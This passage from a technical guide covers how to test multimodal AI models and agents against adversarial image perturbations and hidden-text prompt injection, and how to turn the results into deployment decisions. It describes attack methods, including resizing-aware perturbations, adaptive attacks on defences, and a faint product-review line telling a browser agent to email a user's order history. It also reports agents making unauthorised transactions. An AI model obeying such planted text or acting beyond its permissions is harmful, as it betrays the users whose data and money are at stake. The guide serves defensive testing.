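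Other kinds of processing removed more of the perturbation's effect than resizing did. The table gives the lowest average scores on 40 of the photographs, and a lower score means the processing removed more of the effect.

| Processing after the image is shrunk | SRIM | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Slight blur | 0.284 | 0.113 |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 0.150 | 0.101 |
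| Noise of 8/255, then JPEG at quality 75 | 0.077 | 0.070 |
| Encoding and decoding by the editor's own image encoder | 0.400 | 0.143 |

JPEG compression at quality 75 is milder than the quality of 60 that four of the five models tolerated on MME, so it seems usable as a first layer of defence with little loss of performance. However, SRIM prepares its perturbations for resizing, not for JPEG. An attacker who expected compression could include it in the computation in the same way, and the table doesn't show how well JPEG would work against that attack.

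Guo and colleagues tested image editors, not LMMs, and computed the perturbations on the editors' own publicly available encoder. The same averaging applies to any system that shrinks images, but the size of its effect on an LMM must be tested separately. The coarse patterns may also be easier to see. At one megapixel, SRIM's shrunken photographs differed from the shrunken originals by 0.207 on the same measure, compared with 0.067 to 0.153 for the earlier methods. Testers should therefore show people the shrunken copy as well as the full-size file.

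This processing is unlikely to stop an instruction written in pale letters of ordinary size, because compression that keeps a bill legible will usually keep the instruction legible too.

### Vision encoders trained on attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Most of this work on LMMs concerns the widely used CLIP encoder. The training objective is:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,T(t)\big)\Big]$$

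Here F<sub>θ</sub> is the image encoder with adjustable weights θ, T is the fixed text encoder, and L measures how badly an image x matches its caption t. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that makes the match worst, and the outer step adjusts the image encoder so that the attacked image matches its caption again.

A developer needs to fine-tune the image encoder against adversarial attacks only once. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) retrained CLIP's encoder, replaced LLaVA's original encoder with it, and tested the result on classification, captioning and questions about images. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), adjusting an existing encoder takes far fewer resources than adversarial training from scratch. Customers of closed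 models can't replace the encoder, so this defence is available only to developers who control the weights.

The protection is still modest. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) retrained a CLIP encoder on attacked web images with their captions and tested it on 14 sets of images. Average accuracy was 56.07 percent on ordinary images, 35.13 percent under a standard white-box attack limited to 1/255, and 33.62 percent under AutoAttack, a tougher collection of attacks. Even after retraining, changes of a single grey level reduced the encoder's accuracy by more than a third. TokRA's attacks on Qwen3-VL were most effective at 4/255 and above, and a result at 1/255 doesn't show how well a retrained encoder would resist attacks of that size.

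Accuracy on ordinary images also falls. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) describes the loss from standard adversarial fine-tuning as severe and proposes a way to reduce it that also works on LLaVA. Even a small loss can outweigh a large gain in robustness, because the loss affects every image, not just attacked ones. If an insurer receives 10,000 honest photographs and 10 attacked ones, a defence that raises the error rate on the honest photographs by one percentage point causes 100 more mistakes and prevents at most 10.

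A retrained encoder may also ignore changes that matter, as the robust digit classifiers did. The tester should repeat the test for missed changes after replacing the encoder, using the same decisive and irrelevant edits.

Attackers can also change the text and the image together. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applied adversarial training to CLIP's text encoder and improved its accuracy on attacked text. The researchers hardened the image and text encoders separately and did not test an attack on both at once, which they acknowledge might still succeed.

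### Certified smoothing

An encoder trained on attacks may fail against a new attack, but smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this answer can withstand:

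$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and p is the share of noisy copies on which the model gives the winning answer. Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the function called z in the formula for d′. No change with a length below R can alter the vote, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

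The guarantee works because a small change to the picture shifts the noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, a change of length r reduces the winning share from p to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) − r/σ), where Φ converts the distance back into a share. The answer is safe as long as this share stays above one half. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.32.

A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 pixel image by 4/255 has a length of (4/255) × √150,528, or about 6.1. This is 19 times the certified radius. The smoothed model might still withstand the attack, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

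More noise doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 noisy copies, even if the model gives the same answer every time. To reach a radius of 6.1 that way, σ would have to be about 1.5, so the typical noise added to each pixel would be larger than the full range from black to white. In their results on ImageNet photographs, accuracy falls quickly as noise increases.

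| Noise σ | Correct on ordinary images | Certified radius | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

Even the lowest noise in the table has a standard deviation of about 64 grey levels, while people in the LMM-JND study noticed noise of about 2. Noise that strong would probably make small print on a bill unreadable. The model also has to be able to handle the noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. A vote over 100 noisy copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds and was right 65 percent of the time, so a developer could use the vote in production and certify only a sample of images.

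Smoothing needs a fixed set of possible answers, but LMMs write sentences. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a second model to sort the answers into groups, such as harmful and harmless, before counting votes. Running 1,000 noisy copies through LLaVA 1.6 on four A100 GPUs took about 38 seconds. Running 100 took 2.8 seconds and gave a certified radius about 60 percent as large. The paper plots results for four harmful requests, one of which could not be certified as safe because the model answered most of its noisy copies harmfully.

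They also prove that the certificate holds as long as the sorting model is wrong less than half the time. The proof assumes that the model is as likely to mislabel a harmful answer as a harmless one, which a tester should check. Suppose 45 percent of the answers are harmless, and the sorting model mislabels a fifth of the harmful ones but makes no other errors. It would count 56 percent as harmless and could certify that most answers are harmless when most are harmful.

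The smoothing method covers only changes to the image. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended it to attackers who both alter an image and add words to the prompt. They prove that separate certificates for the image and the text don't add up to a joint one. On a safety filter, their joint certificate covered an average image radius of 3.76 with one added token (a word or part of a word), compared with 3.99 for the image alone.

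These radii are much larger than 0.32 partly because the filter doesn't use a majority vote. It blocks an input if it judges more than 0.0046 percent of the noisy copies unsafe, and the formula becomes:

$$R = \sigma\,[\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)]$$

With this threshold τ, the earlier example of σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9 gives a radius of 1.3 instead of 0.32. But a single unsafe verdict among 10,000 copies exceeds the threshold, so the filter may block many harmless pictures. Delattre and colleagues checked that noise alone did not trigger it on their examples, and report that smoothing made the filter less accurate on ordinary inputs. Certification with 10,000 copies on an H100 GPU took about 156 seconds for an image alone and about 500 seconds for the joint version.

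Smoothing guarantees a stable answer, which isn't always the right one, so a model can keep reporting a tumour after someone erases it from the image. If the tumour covers 20 × 20 pixels and is 8 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it, erasing it is a change of length 1.1, well within a certified radius of 2. The guarantee also rarely covers written instructions added to an image, because turning just 100 white pixels black is a change of length 17.

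### Previews, permissions and confirmation

The remaining defences leave the model as it is and change the system around it.

**A preview** shows the user the processed image, so the user can also see words that appear only after shrinking. The preview has to be the exact picture the model receives, so the application should do the resizing itself, as in the test for hidden text. Previews take the user time to check and are useless in a process that nobody watches. They also rely on human eyesight, so they don't help with perturbations or text too faint for the user to notice. A test of a preview should compare how many altered images people catch during their normal work with and without it.

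**Permissions** limit what the system can do, whatever the model has seen. An insurer might allow automatic payments only up to 200, so a driver who files three claims a year can steal at most 600 without review by an adjuster. A browser agent might be blocked from sending email while it is reading an outside website. The limit works equally well against a perturbation, a hidden instruction or a forged digit, as long as ordinary software enforces it. Telling the model to obey the limit is not enough, because a misled model may ignore the instruction.

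Permissions are the easiest defence to test, because the tester doesn't need an attack that works. The tester sends the system the worst action an attacker could want, as if the model had chosen it, and checks whether the software refuses. However, permissions limit how much work can be automated. If the system can't approve repair bills above 200, and 70 percent of bills exceed that limit, adjusters still have to handle most of the work.

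Limiting a model's permissions helps less when its answer itself does the harm. An AI content moderator that misses a prohibited photograph does the damage by letting it through. A hospital can still limit the damage from a wrong reading by letting the model move scans forward in the queue but never remove one from a radiologist's list.

**Confirmation** means that the system asks a person before it does something consequential. It can work even if both the model and the user misjudged the image, because the user judges the action instead. Someone who asked for a summary of a photograph will probably refuse a request to email their calendar to a stranger. An adjuster asked to "approve 780 for repairs" has much less evidence that something is wrong, since 780 looks like a normal amount. The request has to show the bill or, better still, a figure from the garage's own records.

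The software should write the confirmation request from the action's actual details, such as the recipient, the amount and the attached data. If the model writes it and has been misled, it can describe a theft as routine. People also stop reading requests that appear too often. A tester can measure this by inserting harmless dummy requests that users should refuse, at a realistic rate, and counting how many they approve.

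### Why fixed attack sets overstate safety

The simplest way to test a defence is to collect attack images that work on the undefended model and see how many still work once the defence is added. This almost always makes the defence look better than it is, because the attacker didn't know about it when making the images. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the images with it in mind.

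Guo and colleagues tested two methods on photographs shrunk eightfold, using the same editor and a perturbation budget of 4/255. PCA, an earlier method whose perturbations were computed at one megapixel, scored 0.077, while SRIM scored 0.466. A tester who used only the PCA images would conclude that resizing is a good defence.

Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that stronger attackers had later broken many defences that seemed to work. Nasr and colleagues similarly concluded in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that language model defences that look strong against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker adapts to them.

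An adaptive test starts with the attack on the undefended system, which confirms that the attack works at all. The tester runs the same images through the defence and then computes new ones with the defence included:

- For compression, resizing and blurring, the attack computation includes the processing. If the settings are random or unknown, it covers the whole range and checks the weakest case.
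- For a retrained encoder, the tester attacks the new encoder instead of reusing images made for the old one.
- For smoothing, the attack tries to change the share of votes across noisy copies.
- For previews and confirmation, the tester makes the hidden text look like part of the page and the requested action look routine.

Delattre and colleagues, for example, attacked smoothing by trying to increase the share of noisy copies that the filter judged safe. This share reached about 74 percent within the certified limits and 90 percent with four extra tokens, but getting past the filter would have required more than 99.995 percent. An attack within the limits shouldn't succeed if the proof is right, but it can still reveal a mistake in the software. Testing beyond the limits shows how much protection remains when the guarantee no longer applies.

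The tester should count an image as broken if any of the attacks works on it. If three attacks each succeed on 20 of 100 images, an attacker who can try all three may succeed on as many as 60. The tester must attack combined defences, such as compression and a retrained encoder, together, because an adaptive attacker looks for images that get past both.

An attack may fail because its software is broken rather than because the defence is good. One check is to raise the budget to 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture with the target image. The model should then report the target about as often as it does for the unaltered target image. If it doesn't, the attack needs fixing before its results at 4/255 can be used to judge the defence.

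### The defences compared

| Defence | What it can stop | Main cost | How it fails | Does it help once the model is misled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compression, blurring and noise** | Finely patterned perturbations | Lost detail, and changed answers on some models | The attacker includes the processing in the computation | No |
| **Resizing** | Perturbations made for the full-size image | Small print becomes unreadable | Coarse patterns survive, and some resizing methods reveal hidden text | No |
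| **Adversarially trained encoder** | Some perturbations within a small budget | Lower accuracy on ordinary images, and access to the weights | Larger budgets, written instructions and joint attacks on image and text | No |
| **Certified smoothing** | Every change shorter than R | Many model runs per image, and heavy noise | Most realistic changes are longer than R, and the stable answer may be wrong | No |
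| **Preview of the processed image** | Text that appears only after shrinking | The user's time | The change is too faint to see, or nobody looks | Only if the user notices the change |
| **Limited permissions** | Actions outside the limit, whatever caused them | Less automation | The harm is within the limit, or the answer itself is the harm | Yes |
| **Confirmation before consequential actions** | Actions that a person can recognise as wrong | Interruptions | The action looks routine, or the user approves without reading | Yes, if the request shows what is wrong |

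## Turning test results into a deployment decision

The tests measure how often particular attacks succeed on particular images, and a company has to use those rates to decide whether to deploy one system. Before testing starts, it should write down the highest risk it will accept, because it is tempting to change the limit after seeing the results.

### What a test with no successful attacks proves

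Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to fool a model and all of them fail. The true success rate, p, may still be above zero, because n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that probability drops to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1 percent. Even at that rate, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63 percent.

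| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound per attempt | Chance that 100 attempts at that rate succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Testers must see about 5,800 attacks fail in a row to show that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If one of 300 test attacks succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is about 1.6 percent, compared with 1 percent if all 300 fail.

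The attempts also have to be independent. If the tester sent each of 30 images ten times, and the model nearly always responds the same way to the same image, the 300 results contain little more information than 30 would. The bound is then closer to 9.5 percent.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic found no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, up to 2.3 percent of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. The result is very good, but the test is too small to support the word "solved".

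Even the 2.3 percent bound is valid only if the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will face. Testers instead choose attacks that are known, convenient or published, and real attackers look for whatever the testers left out. The bound therefore applies only to further attempts of the kind tested.

In the earlier comparison of transfer attacks, PRAFAttack usually worked on all six models, but a tester who made 300 independent attempts on the same models with AnyAttack would have about a 30 percent chance of seeing no success. More attempts with AnyAttack would have produced a tighter bound on its success rate without revealing the models' vulnerability to PRAFAttack, so the adaptive tests described earlier matter more than a large sample.

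Extrapolating from one attempt to many is also risky. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. A single strong injection succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. A likely explanation is that some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard, so an attacker who has failed fifty times is probably facing a hard one.

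The independence formula overstated the risk there, but it could understate the risk from attackers who learn from each failure. Testers should therefore measure attack success after different numbers of attempts, up to the maximum the threat model allows.

### A combined risk for a browser agent

The risk from an attack depends on its success rate in testing and on everything else that has to go wrong for it to cause harm. For example, a hypothetical browser agent orders office supplies, reads shop pages from screenshots, and can send email from the user's account. An attacker posts a product review containing a faint line of text that tells the agent to email the user's order history to an outside address.

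The theft needs the agent to read the line (R) and obey it (O), the user not to notice (U), and nothing to block the action (B):

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(R)\,P(O\mid R)\,P(U\mid R,O)\,P(B\mid R,O,U)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The table gives invented results and the 95 percent interval for each rate. The last column shows how the overall risk changes when one rate moves across its interval and the others stay fixed.

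| Step | Test result | Rate | 95% interval | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the line | 120 of 200 images | 60% | 53–67% | 1.0–1.2% |
| Agent obeys a line it has read | 6 of 120 images | 5% | 1.9–10.6% | 0.4–2.3% |
| User does not notice | 27 of 30 people | 90% | 73–98% | 0.9–1.2% |
| Nothing blocks the action | 20 of 50 harmful actions | 40% | 26–55% | 0.7–1.5% |

The product of the four rates is 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.40, or about 1.1 percent for each visit to an attacked page. Suppose the company accepts at most 2 percent.

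Halving any of the rates halves the risk, so the formula alone doesn't show which measurement matters most. That depends on how far each rate might be from its estimate. Obedience is the only rate whose interval is wide enough to put the risk above the 2 percent limit, because its estimate comes from just six cases. If a test with ten times as many images also gave an obedience rate of 5 percent, the risk would stay below the limit, between about 0.8 and 1.4 percent.

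Better measurements of perception would not change this decision. The risk would be 1.8 percent if the agent read every hidden line, and 1.2 percent if users never noticed one. Perception would matter far more if the agent read only 2 percent of the lines. The risk would then be about 0.04 percent, and a new image size limit that raised the reading rate to 60 percent would multiply it by 30.

The interval for blocked actions is misleading because the attacker chooses the action. Someone who knows which 20 of the 50 actions get through will ask for one of them. For that attacker, the last rate is 100 percent and the overall risk is 2.7 percent, which is over the company's limit. But if the software refuses every email to an address the user has never written to, this theft fails no matter what the model reads. The permissions therefore affect the decision most, and the tester can determine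 them by reading the software's rules.

Instructing the model to ask for approval can reduce unauthorised actions, but it doesn't count as a block. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of agents on deliberately difficult workplace tasks, with and without a policy on when to ask the user. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent, and Astra's from 6.8 to 4.3 percent. A rule enforced by software would probably stop nearly all such transactions.

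### When the four rates depend on each other

The formula is exact if the tester measures each rate on the cases that passed the previous steps, but it can be far off if the tester multiplies averages from separate experiments.

Multiplying the average rate at which the agent reads hidden text by the average rate at which users miss it can overstate the risk. Suppose half the attack images use very faint text, which the agent reads 20 percent of the time and users never notice. The other half use darker text, which the agent always reads and users miss 20 percent of the time. On average, the agent reads the text 60 percent of the time and users miss it 60 percent of the time, which multiply to 36 percent. But with either kind of image, the agent reads the text unnoticed in only 20 percent of cases.

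The error can also go the other way, because the same person often has to notice the text and judge the confirmation request. Suppose users are attentive half the time. An attentive user misses the text 20 percent of the time and approves the theft 10 percent of the time. A distracted user always misses the text and approves the theft 90 percent of the time. Multiplying the average rates, 60 percent and 50 percent, gives 30 percent. The correct figure is 46 percent, because distracted users usually fail at both steps.

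Running the whole chain at once would avoid these errors, but measuring a risk of 1 percent that way would require thousands of people. As a practical compromise, the tester can automate the software-only steps, run them on the same images, and report results separately for each contrast level. The tester can then show people the few images that worked best and record whether they notice the text and whether they approve the action.

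### From a rate to a cost

The acceptable attack success rate depends on how much loss each successful attack causes. If users make a million visits a month and one page in 1,000 contains the planted line, 1,000 visits are exposed and about 11 lead to stolen order histories. If each theft costs 400 to remedy, the monthly loss is about 4,300, which may be less than the agent saves. If the agent could send payments and each theft took 5,000, the loss at the same rate would be about 54,000.

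The least reliable number in this estimate is probably the attack rate of one page in 1,000. It depends on how many people attempt attacks, which could rise quickly after someone publishes a method that works. A company should therefore check whether it could still afford the loss if attacks became 10 or 100 times as common.

Average losses are a poor guide when the harm is irreversible. A hospital can't offset a missed tumour against time saved on other scans, so it might limit the model's permissions however low the measured attack rate is. The factors also differ for the other deployments compared earlier. For a robot, the chance that a person fails to intervene is close to 100 percent.

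Test results can lead to a restricted or delayed deployment as well as a simple yes or no. The company could deploy the office-supplies agent with email switched off, allow it to email only known addresses, or delay its release until a larger test has measured obedience. Each restriction would make the agent less useful in ordinary work, and the company should measure how much before choosing.

### What a test report must state

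A success rate means little without the conditions that produced it. The table lists what a report needs, with entries for the invented agent.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| **Exact model** | Dated model version, developer's instructions, and which safeguards were on |
| **Preprocessing version** | Application build number, resizing method, long edge reduced to 1,568 pixels, saved copies of what the model received |
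| **Attacker's access** | Can post reviews, cannot see the agent's answers, has no model weights |
| **Budget** | Contrast ratios from 1.1 to 3, letters 8 to 20 pixels high after resizing, no pixel perturbations tested |
| **Viewing conditions** | 30 office workers at their own screens, normal speed, no warning |
| **Success criterion** | An email containing the order history leaves a dummy account |
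| **Controls** | The same pages without the line, and with the line in large black letters |
| **Number of attempts** | 200 images, one attempt each, with failed and invalid runs included |
| **Harm to normal use** | Share of ordinary orders the agent fails to complete, with and without the defences |

A model's name doesn't identify the exact version or safeguards tested. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same weights but have different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair specifies which one each evaluation used. OpenAI warns that the scores for older models in its Astra card may come from later versions than those it launched, so a buyer who still runs the original version may be looking at scores for a different one.

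Safeguards can affect test results as much as the model does. In browser tests that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker who adapted to the model and had 100 attempts per test environment succeeded 8.0 percent of the time without safeguards. Older safeguards reduced this rate only to 7.6 percent, while newer ones reduced it to 1.4 percent.

Those percentages cover only attacks the model encountered. This is a sensible way to measure resistance, because an agent that never opens the infected page has no attack to resist. But the percentages don't measure the share of all tasks that end in harm, so a report has to state the denominator as well as the success criterion.

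The report should also list the attacks the tester left out. Without a line such as "No pixel perturbations tested", a reader may assume that a general claim of robustness covers those attacks. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed developers' own documentation with similar questions in mind. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a comparison of system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability, without testing the models.

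### When to test again

A change to the system makes only some test results out of date. The four steps in the browser example help decide which tests to repeat.

- **A new model or new safeguards:** repeat the reading and obedience tests, even if the developer describes the update as an improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 was less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7 in several settings, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 acknowledges.
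- **A change in preprocessing:** repeat every test that depends on fine detail, including resizing attacks and tiny text. A different image size limit, file format or resizing library is enough to require this.
- **New tools or permissions:** test again which harmful actions the software lets through. The reading rate may not have changed, but the same obeyed instruction can now do more damage.
- **A change in how people work:** repeat the noticing and confirmation tests if users now leave the agent alone, or if an insurer's adjusters open one claim in a hundred instead of one in twenty.
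- **A better attack:** recompute the attack results when researchers publish a stronger method or an incident reveals a new one. The system may be identical, but the old success rate no longer describes what an attacker can do.

Model updates can arrive every few weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its successor on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements. Sharper vision might help the model catch a forged digit or make it read a hidden line that its predecessor missed, so both tests need repeating.

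OpenAI's Astra card shows how a model's permissions can change while the model stays the same. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", which are always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. A company that had tested Astra only as a chatbot would know very little about the risk of letting it work unattended as a dot.

A developer may also change a hosted service without the customer noticing. The customer can check for such changes by sending the same 200 images every week and comparing the answers. A fixed set overstates how safe a defence is, but it works well for detecting change. A jump in the reading rate from 60 to 75 percent is unlikely to be chance, so the full test is due.

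### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish much more about prompt injection than they did a few years ago, but most of it doesn't cover what someone testing image inputs would want to know.

In its Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model resisted indirect prompt injection in 99.79 percent of queries in an internal automated test, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attacks succeeded independently in 0.21 percent of queries, the chance of at least one success in 100 queries would be 19 percent. In an outside test, Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of cases against Astra with safeguards and 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

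The company can't replace the 5 percent obedience rate in the browser example with 0.21 percent. The published figure combines reading with obeying and averages over many kinds of attack, so it doesn't measure how often Astra obeys faint text in a screenshot once it has read the text.

The card's image test sends prohibited requests that combine text and pictures and measures whether the model answers safely. The user is the attacker in this test but the victim in a hidden-text attack. OpenAI reports general improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, with a statistically insignificant decline on hateful content. The vision and robustness sections contain no separate results for instructions hidden in images or for adversarial perturbations.

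Anthropic has published attack success rates by type of agent and number of attempts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, summarised the results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. On a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A company that read only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk for an agent that works from the screen.

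The newer figures are much lower. The Decoder reports attack success rates of 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent for Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but also a greater likelihood than its predecessors of following some malicious instructions. Comparing these rates with OpenAI's 8.5 percent is risky because the selected attacks and the safeguards may differ.

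Graphical interfaces still seem harder to defend. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan test, where most of its remaining vulnerability was in graphical computer use. Vision may not be the cause, because graphical tasks also tend to be longer and give an agent more ways to do harm. Separating the causes would require giving the agent the same instruction once as page text and once in a screenshot.

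The Fable 5.1 card's contents list has sections on injection in coding, computer use and browser use, but none on adversarial perturbations or changes that a model misses. An agent can encounter an instruction in a screenshot during the computer-use tests, but a success rate doesn't show how faint the text was or whether a person would have seen it.

Google publishes the least of the three in its model documentation. VentureBeat's comparison of the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.x lists injection tests on four kinds of agent for Anthropic, one for OpenAI and none for Google. The comparison doesn't cover Gemini 4 Argon, and Google may have run tests that it didn't publish. The Decoder reports attack rates as high as 92 percent for older models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but again without a separate result for images.

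These documents can help a buyer compare models or notice that screen-based agents need extra care. They do not include any of the four rates for the hypothetical shopping agent, so the company would have to measure those itself.

### Standards and law

None of the three main reference documents requires or recommends a perception threshold for people or for models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2025. The report classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and covers altered inputs and indirect prompt injection. A tester can use its vocabulary to write a threat model, but the guide is voluntary and sets no maximum attack success rate.

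Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their developers must include measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The article does not specify a perturbation budget, number of attempts or viewing conditions. Tests of altered images could help a developer show compliance, while a table of thresholds with no evidence about attacks would be much weaker support.

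These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An LMM that ranks job applicants would normally fall under the first date, and many systems that read medical images under the second. The Act's entry on insurance concerns pricing and risk assessment for life and health cover, so a system that checks car repair bills may fall outside Article 15.

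The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model developers to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework covers. The code's safety and security chapter asks developers of the most capable models to evaluate systemic risks and check that safeguards hold up under attack. It focuses on dangers such as biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer could meet those commitments without measuring whether its model follows instructions in pale text on a shopping page, and the company that deploys the shopping agent doesn't sign the code.
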